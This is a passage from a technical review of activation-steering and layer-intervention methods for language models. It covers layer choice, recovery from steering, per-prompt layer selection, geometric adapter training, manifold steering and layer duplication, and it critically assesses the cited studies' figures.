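The first term is the model's original preference on this question. The second is the same for every question in a given language, so steering can only move the model's preference towards A or B by a fixed amount. That would raise accuracy if the model had been choosing one letter too often, which seems likely because accuracy without steering was only 54.5%, and guessing would give 50%. Counting how often the model chose each letter before and after steering would test this explanation.

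Layer 6 is different because 41 layers follow it, so the vector could affect how the model processes the question, or it could change the preference between the letters indirectly. The half-point difference between layers 6 and 47 means little because it comes from 900 validation questions, which Wang and Koehn also used to choose the steering strength. On new questions, the gain at layer 47 was 11.3 points. They kept that layer for their main experiments partly because "the last layer" is an easy rule to apply to models of different depths.

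### Recovery from steering

Many steering tests use multiple-choice questions, so they measure the effect on a single token. Over a longer answer, the model may go back to what it would have said without steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models for explanations while strengthening an unrelated feature at every token. In one trial, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probabilities and strengthened a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still active.

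Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. In 3.8% of all responses, its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, recovered successfully in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 responses. These figures include only explicit restarts, so they exclude any response in which the model drifted back to the topic without comment.

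The model restarts its answer only when the steering strength is within a narrow range. Weak steering doesn't push the model off topic, and very strong steering produces repetition or nonsense. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by about a quarter.

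Much of the model's tendency to restart seems to come from the text it has already written. When researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. The recovery afterwards is harder to explain this way, because under the same steering, the model's own text after a correction improved more than text that continued from an on-topic opening of the same length. So the model may do more than continue the topic already on the page.

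McKenzie and colleagues took directions from a sparse autoencoder for layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B (63% depth) but added them at layer 33 (41% depth) because steering there gave higher-quality results. A feature's direction can therefore be useful well before the layer where researchers found it. This only works if the direction represents something similar at both layers, which the residual stream makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

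That choice also complicates the comparison between models. McKenzie and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. The number of layers left after the intervention is another possible cause of the differences. Llama-3.3-70B had about 47 layers left, while the smaller models had between 10 and 24. If later layers help counteract the steering, the largest model had the best chance to recover. Adding the same vector at several depths in Llama-3.3-70B would help test this. It would also show whether steering early involves a trade-off, since the layers that turn a concept into behaviour could also cancel it.

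### Sweeps and a layer for each input

The most reliable way to find a good layer for steering is to steer at every layer and compare the results. A researcher computes a vector for each layer, adds it at several strengths on a set of validation prompts, chooses the best combination, and tests it on new prompts. This is simple but can take many runs. If Wang and Koehn tried all 25 of their non-zero strengths at all 48 layers on their 900 validation questions, they needed 1,080,000 runs. Each run is short because the model only has to score two letters, and generating full written answers would take far more compute per run.

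A layer sweep normally gives one layer for each behaviour. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) argues that the best layer also depends on the prompt. For example, a positive film review might draw on concepts such as good acting, and a positive restaurant review on concepts such as flavour, which the model may represent at different layers.

They tested this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with 13 sets of questions about personality and risky behaviour. For each question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model was to give the target answer than the other one. The slope of a line fitted to these points is the question's "steerability". A negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the target answer.

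Choosing the best layer for each question increased average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with the best fixed layer. On average, the best layer was 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. But the steerability gains are an upper limit, because the researchers chose each layer after seeing how well it worked on that question, and in practice they would have to predict it.

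Their method, W2S, does this with a small neural network. They steer the model at every layer on each training question, label the question with the layer that worked best, and train the network to predict this label from an embedding of the prompt. With 400 training questions, 32 layers and six non-zero strengths, this takes 76,800 runs for each behaviour. A sweep for a fixed layer on the same questions takes the same number of runs, so W2S adds only the time needed to train the network (under a minute) and to choose a layer for each new prompt (less than a second).

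The table gives average steerability on new questions. "Mean difference" uses one vector per layer for all prompts, while "learned" uses a network to produce a different vector for each prompt.

| Model | Vector | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen per prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mean difference | 1.26 | 1.50 | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Learned | 2.10 | 2.36 | 13% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Mean difference | 1.49 | 1.68 | 12% |
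| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Learned | 1.89 | 2.07 | 10% |

Choosing a layer for each prompt helped in every row but achieved only part of the possible gain. Improving the vector helped more than improving the choice of layer. Replacing the mean difference with a learned vector at a fixed layer increased steerability by 67% in Llama and 26% in Qwen.

The more useful benefit may be that steering fails on fewer prompts. With the mean-difference vector in Llama, the share of questions that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85%. W2S also did better on average when Gadgil and colleagues added prompt text that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, although they had trained it without such text.

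Results for written answers were less consistent. On a safety dataset, Llama's average steerability was slightly negative with the fixed layer and positive with W2S. Even with W2S, only 56% of the examples moved in the intended direction when the mean-difference vector was used. With the learned vector, W2S did slightly worse than a fixed layer on truthfulness in Qwen, though the difference was within the margin of error. W2S also improved results in a third, newer model, Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers.

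### Predicting a layer without steering

A few methods try to predict the best layer from activations alone. For steering the output language, *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes choosing a layer where languages share some structure but remain distinct. A vector couldn't select a language if the model represented them all in the same way, and changing the language might damage the meaning if the model represented them completely separately.

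At each layer, the method computes a vector for each of 21 languages by subtracting the average activation for the other languages from the average for that one. It then computes how strongly each pair of vectors correlates. If $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of this correlation matrix, the alignment score $f$ and the separability score $s$ are

$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad s = 1-f.$$

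The method chooses layers where the two scores cross. Since $s = 1-f$, these are the layers where $f$ is 0.5. The study presents this threshold as a working definition that may not be the best one.

The score $f$ also probably doesn't measure what languages have in common. Each vector shows how one language differs from the others, so the 21 vectors, suitably weighted, add up to zero and can't all point the same way. A high $f$ therefore means that one axis accounts for much of the difference between languages, with some languages on each side. For example, a layer could score highly because it separates European languages from Asian ones, rather than because it represents all languages alike.

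The rule still made useful predictions. It selected layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B (33% and 55% depth) and layers 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B (41–47%). When the researchers prompted a model in one language and steered it towards another, these layers gave the best overall balance between producing the right language and preserving quality. The rule also predicted a failure. For a public set of sparse autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the scores didn't cross meaningfully at any layer, and steering with those autoencoders helped little at any depth.

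The best layer changed when the prompt and the steering vector called for the same language. In that case, quality improved steadily towards the later layers in Llama, while the earlier layers did better in Gemma. So even for one model and one kind of vector, the best depth depends on whether the vector has to change the model's behaviour or only reinforce it.

TopoSteer, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, applies to a wider range of behaviours. For each pair of matching and non-matching answers, it subtracts one activation from the other after putting all the coordinates on a common scale. Each pair gives a point, and the layer's score is the total length of the shortest tree that connects all the points:

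$$s_\ell = \sum_{e \in \text{tree}} \text{length}(e).$$

A layer scores highly when its pairs differ from one another in many ways. Moving all the points by the same amount leaves the tree unchanged, so the score does not depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector. This is strange for a method that selects layers for steering. A single average vector should work best when the differences are similar across pairs, but TopoSteer gives higher scores to layers where they are spread out. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, as the spread increases at one layer, their score rises while separability falls. The proof shows that the two scores can rank layers in opposite orders, but not that the layer with more spread is better for steering.

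The main competitor, LayerNavigator, combines separability with how closely the pairs' differences agree in direction. The second version of TopoSteer first rescales every difference to the same length, so only its direction matters. The table gives the average probability of the matching answer across the five models when the researchers steered one, two or three layers at once.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
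|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% | 79.9% | 78.9% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| TopoSteer, equal lengths | 79.2% | 83.1% | 82.2% |

TopoSteer does better than LayerNavigator in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers, ties in one and does worse in 7. The equal-length version, which discards the lengths of the differences, does better in 10. This counts against Nguyen and colleagues' argument that earlier scores failed because they ignored how far apart the differences lie, including their lengths.

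Most of TopoSteer's advantage over LayerNavigator comes from Qwen2.5-3B. Without that model, its average lead is between 0.1 and 0.7 points. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two methods sometimes chose very different depths. For conscientiousness, intervening near the output worked much better than intervening in the middle. LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23, and the matching answer had a probability of 51.6%. The equal-length version of TopoSteer chose layers 33 to 35, and the probability was 84.9%.

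TopoSteer chooses a layer without any steering runs, using only the activations already collected to build the vectors. How much this helps depends on how long the steering runs would take. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that learns from steering runs and chooses several layers for each prompt. It averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for the main version of TopoSteer, and took about 16 minutes for all six tasks instead of 8. The equal-length version of TopoSteer averaged 81.5%, but it beat the learned method only in Qwen2.5-3B. For short tests like these, better results in most models seem worth a few extra minutes of measurement.

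### Steering every layer

A prompt can also steer a model, and it can influence every layer. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measure this influence by running the same response with and without an instruction such as "be humorous" and subtracting the activations. In principle, a researcher could target the layer where the instruction changes the activations most, but Heyman and Vandeputte don't test this rule. They study whether steering can imitate a prompt more closely, and most of their single-layer experiments use layers that worked well in earlier papers.

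They found that an instruction affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas the usual methods add the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a simple function to set the strength at each token from its activation. If $z$ is the steering vector and $w$ and $b$ are learned, the new activation is

$$h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w^\top h + b)\,z,$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. They applied this either at one layer or at all of them, and compared it with a constant vector. The table gives scores out of 100 for how strongly the responses showed three traits ("evil", sycophantic and hallucinating), at a strength of steering that left the text about as coherent as prompting did.

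| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering all layers makes a much larger difference here than choosing a layer does in the other studies. Part of the difference may come from training, which can adjust the all-layer versions' vectors, one for each layer, to work together. A better single layer could also exist, since Heyman and Vandeputte did not search for one with their own method.

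Steering all layers was not always better than steering a single layer. On a benchmark of formatting instructions, Mistral-7B followed instructions slightly less often with one version of all-layer steering than with single-layer steering. In Gemma-2-9B, the same version raised accuracy from 66.1% to 71.9% but lowered coherence from 95.5 to 82.3.

Their comparison of activations also supports part of the argument for intervening in the middle layers. Adding a single vector made the activations at that layer *less* like those from a prompt than they were without it, but the activations became more similar again in later layers. Later layers can therefore bring the activations from a crude intervention closer to those a prompt produces, but only if enough layers remain after it.

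### Choosing for a purpose

The figures below come from an invented example in which a researcher wants a 32-layer model to write more positive restaurant reviews. The researcher has trained a probe for positive opinions and added a vector of the same relative strength at each of four layers.

| Layer | Relative depth | Probe accuracy | Increase in positive reviews | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
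| 6 | 19% | 70% | 14 points | 9 points |
| 13 | 41% | 85% | 30 points | 4 points |
| 18 | 56% | 92% | 36 points | 12 points |
| 27 | 84% | 95% | 8 points | 1 point |

Layer 27 is the best choice for a monitor that only detects positive opinions, where its weak steering effect doesn't matter. Layer 18 is the obvious choice for showing that the vector can have a large effect. None of these columns shows where the model normally forms its opinion. Finding that out would require patching activations between ordinary prompts.

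Layer 13 looks better for a system that has to write readable reviews, but the strength of steering can also be changed. Zhou and colleagues use a simple model for choosing when to steer a diffusion model, in which the effect grows in proportion to the strength and the penalty grows with its square. Under the same assumptions, multiplying the strength at layer 18 by $\sqrt{4/12} \approx 0.58$ would reduce the loss of fluency from 12 points to 4 and leave an increase of about 21 points. Doubling the strength at layer 27 would also lower fluency by 4 points and give an increase of 16. Layer 13 gives an increase of 30 points for the same loss of fluency, so it is the best of the four layers for this purpose, although it ranks third on the probe.

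## When is a shared component a better target than a whole layer?

A researcher who has chosen a layer still has to decide how much of it to change. A vector added to the residual stream can affect anything that later layers read from it. An edit to one head or a few neurons may have narrower effects, depending on how many tasks use those components. If one head carries a country's name to the last token for questions about both capitals and currencies, strengthening it could improve both kinds of answer, but disabling it would damage both.

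### Measuring side effects

To compare two interventions fairly, a researcher needs to measure, at equal strength, how much each one changes the target task and other tasks that use the same component. Suppose that disabling the head lowers accuracy by 40 points on capitals and 30 on currencies, while a steering vector lowers it by 7 and 5. The vector affects currencies much less, but if both of its effects grew in proportion, a vector strong enough to lower accuracy on capitals by 40 points would lower it on currencies by about 29.

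A broad benchmark can hide this kind of damage. If one exam question in 500 is about currencies, getting all of them wrong lowers the score by only 0.2 percentage points. It is better to find out which tasks depend on the component and test each one separately.

Switching off a shared component can also damage tasks that weren't the target. For example, switching off the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to disable month arithmetic would damage plain addition more than it damaged month arithmetic.

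Li and Subramani's ablations of whole blocks and single neurons showed that larger units tend to be less selective. Even a small shared component needs testing on every task, though, because its influence can change with the instruction.

### Training the geometry instead of the answer

Because calendar questions and sums share number circles, improving the circles might improve the answers. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model scored only 36.3% because the offsets went up to 95 months.

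They froze the model's weights and trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to the existing ones. In the best version, the adapter changed only the MLP in layer 4. The training signal came from layer 18, where the researchers measured the model's position on eight circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 for both the starting month and the offset. Each value had an ideal position on each circle. For each circle, the adapter learned to minimise

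$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_v \frac{\|\hat{\mu}_v-\mu_v\|^2}{r_0^2} + \lambda\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}-\tau\right)^2.$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_v$ is the average position of all prompts with value $v$, $\mu_v$ is the ideal position, $n$ is the number of values and $r_0$ adjusts for the circle's original size. The second term pushes the ratio of $\sigma$, the scatter of individual prompts around their average, to $\sigma_0$, the same scatter in the original model, toward $\tau$. The formula does not include the correct month.

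Both this adapter and ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards the correct answer, used only questions with totals up to 24. The table gives accuracy by total.

| Training | Trained weights | All totals | 2–24 | 25–48 | 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| Geometric, layer 4 | 55,000 | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |
| Ordinary, same adapter | 55,000 | 54.3% | 100% | 68.2% | 30.7% |
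| Ordinary, best adapter | 442,000 | 71.9% | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% |
| Ordinary, all weights | 8 billion | 63.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 42.2% |

The 73.3% and 71.9% are the best results from many settings. When the researchers instead chose the settings by accuracy on totals from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%. The two methods are therefore about equally good overall, but geometric training may generalise further. Across 85 pairs of adapters with the same layer and size, geometric training averaged 47.3% on totals above 36, compared with 35.8% for ordinary training.

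Several controls show that the choice of target matters. Training towards circles in random directions gave 28.4%, and assigning the values to the wrong positions gave 10.2%, both worse than no training. Spacing the values evenly along a line gave 60.5%, so much of the gain comes from making the month and the offset easier to tell apart. The circular arrangement adds about 13 points.

In a patching experiment, the cleaner circles accounted for little of the trained model's improvement in accuracy. Copying the trained model's positions on the eight circles into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 68.9%. Those directions mainly encode the total, which the training never targeted.

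Timing may explain part of this result. Layer 18's MLP performs the addition, so if the patch came after that MLP, the cleaner inputs would have arrived too late to change the total. The adapter could still have helped by giving the MLP cleaner inputs during the normal run. Either way, a shape that works well as a training target can fail as a target for direct intervention.

The adapter also worked best far from where the errors seemed to arise. The model often computed the correct total but converted it to the wrong month, which suggests a fault in the layers after 18. Yet ordinary adapters placed beyond about layer 14 barely helped, while those in earlier layers fixed most errors on totals just beyond the training range. Perhaps later layers convert a total more reliably when they receive a clearer version of it.

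The researchers repeated the method on line breaks, training the first six layers towards an ideal version of the character-count curve. They then tested all the adapters on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on the GSM8K maths problems.

| Model | Result on its own task | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% on months; line breaks off by 13.5 characters | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Months, geometric | 73.3% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
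| Months, ordinary | 71.9% | 65.0% | 53.5% |
| Line breaks, geometric | off by 7.3 characters | 62.5% | 49.8% |
| Line breaks, ordinary | off by 4.6 characters | 64.9% | 52.5% |

For line breaks, geometric training was less effective than ordinary training and had larger side effects. The two line-break adapters had the same size, placement and training texts, so the difference must come from the training signal. Ordinary training rewarded the model for predicting every token in those texts correctly, which probably protected its other abilities. Geometric training reshaped the activations at every token without any such reward. The months adapters also lacked this protection, but they trained only on short questions about months.

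The months result is encouraging, but these benchmarks are a weak test of side effects on shared components. The model uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums, and none of the benchmarks tests these separately. GSM8K comes closest because its problems involve arithmetic.

### Why a straight push can miss

Steering can also go wrong when it ignores the shape of a representation. Imagine the seven weekdays evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of a straight line between two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is at a distance of

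$$\cos(\theta/2)$$

from the centre, which here is only 0.22. If every activation the model normally produces lies near the circle, later layers have never had to interpret a point like this. Between neighbouring days the midpoint is at 0.90, so a short step does much less harm.

The straight path also moves unevenly past the days in between. Over the first 40% of the line, the direction from the centre turns by 36 degrees, which isn't enough to reach Tuesday. Over the next 20%, it turns by 82 degrees and passes both Tuesday and Wednesday. A path around the circle would turn at a constant rate, so each day would take up an equal share of the path.

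Reusing the vector on another day causes a different problem. Adding the Monday-to-Thursday vector to Wednesday gives a point about 2.5 times as far from the centre as any weekday, in a direction close to Thursday's. A three-day shift would have given Saturday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama-3.1-8B. They used questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 (88% depth) and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the averages for two answers, the paths are

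$$\pi_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1-t)h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curved}}(t) = s\big((1-t)u_0 + t\,u_1\big),$$

where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the answers' positions along the curve and $s$ converts a position into an activation. The researchers replaced the model's activation with 50 points along each path, as $t$ went from 0 to 1, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers.

Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, words unrelated to the question sometimes had more probability than any single weekday. Goodfire, the company behind the work, describes a similar failure in a small model that predicts images of a car on a hill. Straight paths in that model crossed "large 'voids' in activation space", and the predicted image became garbled.

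To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's normal answer probabilities. They then added up the distance from this curve along each path, using

$$d(p,q) = -\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i},$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical. The total was 0.34 for curved steering and 0.93 for straight steering on weekdays, and 5.21 and 13.49 on ages. Averaged over the four tasks, curved steering stayed 2.8 times closer to normal behaviour.

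They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of normal outputs. The resulting path was closer to the activation curve than a straight line was (for weekdays, $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the line). This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the search considered only 32 directions, all from the space in which the researchers had fitted the curve.

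The straight and curved paths start and end at the same activations, so someone who only wants the model to answer Thursday instead of Monday can move the activation straight to Thursday's average and get the same result. The curve matters when a researcher wants intermediate values or needs to adjust the strength gradually. Even the curved path isn't entirely natural, because it crosses the small gaps that Gupta and colleagues found between weekdays.

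Steering at layer 28 limits what the result can show about calculation. By then, Llama-3.1-8B has already added the month and the offset and converted the total, so steering replaces the answer without changing how the model reached it. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments change outputs directly and that they have not tested abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, for which nobody knows the right curve in advance. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* presents the method as a blueprint for control, a claim that goes well beyond the weekdays and ages in these tests.

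One of their experiments bears on side effects. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to a 5-by-5 grid, and the model learned which words were neighbours from a long random walk over it. Its activations for the words formed a curved sheet. Steering along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted row with little effect on the column, while steering in a straight line again jumped between distant positions. At least in this task, following the sheet let the researchers change one property without much effect on a closely related one.

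### Running the same layers twice

Layer duplication is a much cruder test of whether part of a model is reusable. Without changing any weights, the researcher runs a block of consecutive layers twice, feeding the first pass's output into the second, and then continues through the remaining layers. A gain in performance suggests that repeating the block's operation is useful, but it doesn't show which components matter. The repetition also applies to every token of every task.

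David Noel Ng, a hobbyist who posts as dnhkng, popularized the method in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*. He reported that repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B improved its score on every benchmark of a public leaderboard. Repeating a single layer did nothing, and repeating too many made the model worse. He suggested that training creates functional circuits that work only when kept whole. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, he asks whether the effect was a fluke of that model.

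*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) tries to predict which blocks are worth repeating without testing them all. One score identifies the depth at which successive layers start to change the residual stream by similar amounts. A second identifies layers that make unusually large changes that vary with the input. In nine models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, the first score selected blocks at roughly 10–25% depth and the second selected blocks at roughly 85–100%, so neither selected the middle.

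Those ranges are predictions, and Panuganti tested only some of them by repeating layers. In Mistral-7B, repeating a three-layer block starting at layer 2 raised accuracy on a small reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/17, so the test probably had 17 questions and the gain was seven questions. The next best block, at layers 17 to 19 (53–59% depth), gained five. A difference of two questions is weak evidence that useful blocks lie outside the middle.

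The study also claims that moving a block by one layer removes the benefit, but its tests on Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B can't show this because successive blocks started five layers apart. For Mistral, the paper gives the predicted block's starting layer as 2 in one place and 3 in another.

Panuganti then used a broader test of 250 reasoning questions:

| Model | Parameters | Original | With repeated layers | Change in correct answers |
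|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Panuganti concludes that duplication helps models up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more, but Ng's gains came from a 72-billion-parameter model. The table also gives this conclusion only limited support. The losses come from two models, and a change of four answers in 250 could easily be chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also beat both larger ones, which suggests that the test measures something besides reasoning ability. The test counted an answer as correct if the expected text appeared anywhere in the response, so the response's format or length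 may have affected the scores.

The side effects are easier to see. In Qwen2.5-7B, repeating a late block kept a perfect score on the small reasoning test but lowered the maths score by 33.1 points. Mistral gained 41.2 points on the small test but lost 5.6 on the broad one. A researcher who looked only at the target task would have missed both losses.

Results from other experiments differ on where the useful blocks are. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, often improved performance by repeating only the self-attention parts of the first layers once or twice. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), the best four-layer blocks to repeat were usually layers 8–11 and 12–15 of 24, in the middle of the network. Those models had extra training to adapt them to the loop, so a block that works there might not work in an unmodified model. An image model in *Inference-Path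 Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers* (2026) had 66 possible blocks, and the paper describes the mechanism behind any improvement as unclear.

Sources also disagree about how many layers to repeat. Ng found that one layer is never enough, but the title of a hobbyist's test of 667 configurations in small models, *One Layer, +12%* (Austin's Nerdy Things), contradicts this. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison. Running layers 9 to 17 repeatedly as a block raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems by 8.7 points. Repeating each layer in place before moving to the next, for the same total number of layer runs, raised it by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Repeating layers in place could move the activations further than the block did, so too little change doesn't explain the smaller gain. The layers seem to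 depend on one another's updated output, which supports treating the block as a unit, at least in that kind of model.

### Matching the target to the purpose

A shared component is the best target when the researcher wants to change the same step in every task that uses it. The addition neurons would suit an attempt to remove addition in general but are a poor choice for changing calendar answers alone. This option also requires the most prior knowledge, because someone must work out what the component does in each task. Merullo and colleagues could repair the colours task with four heads only because they already understood the names circuit and knew the right answer to each prompt.

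A direction is a better choice when the aim is to change one value or concept on certain prompts. The researcher can apply it only to those prompts, which limits the side effects even if many tasks use the same direction. A straight vector is enough if the concept varies along a line, or if the activation only has to reach a known endpoint. For intermediate values of a concept such as weekday or age, the evidence favours following the curve the values lie on.

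Changing a whole layer makes sense when nobody has found a suitable component, or when a fix requires several later steps to improve together. The evidence is stronger for training a small adapter than for repeating layers. The layer-4 adapter doubled accuracy on months without a measurable loss on general benchmarks, while patching the circles directly had almost no effect. Repeating layers needs no training, so it may be worth trying on a small model if the researcher tests the result on every task the model will have to do.
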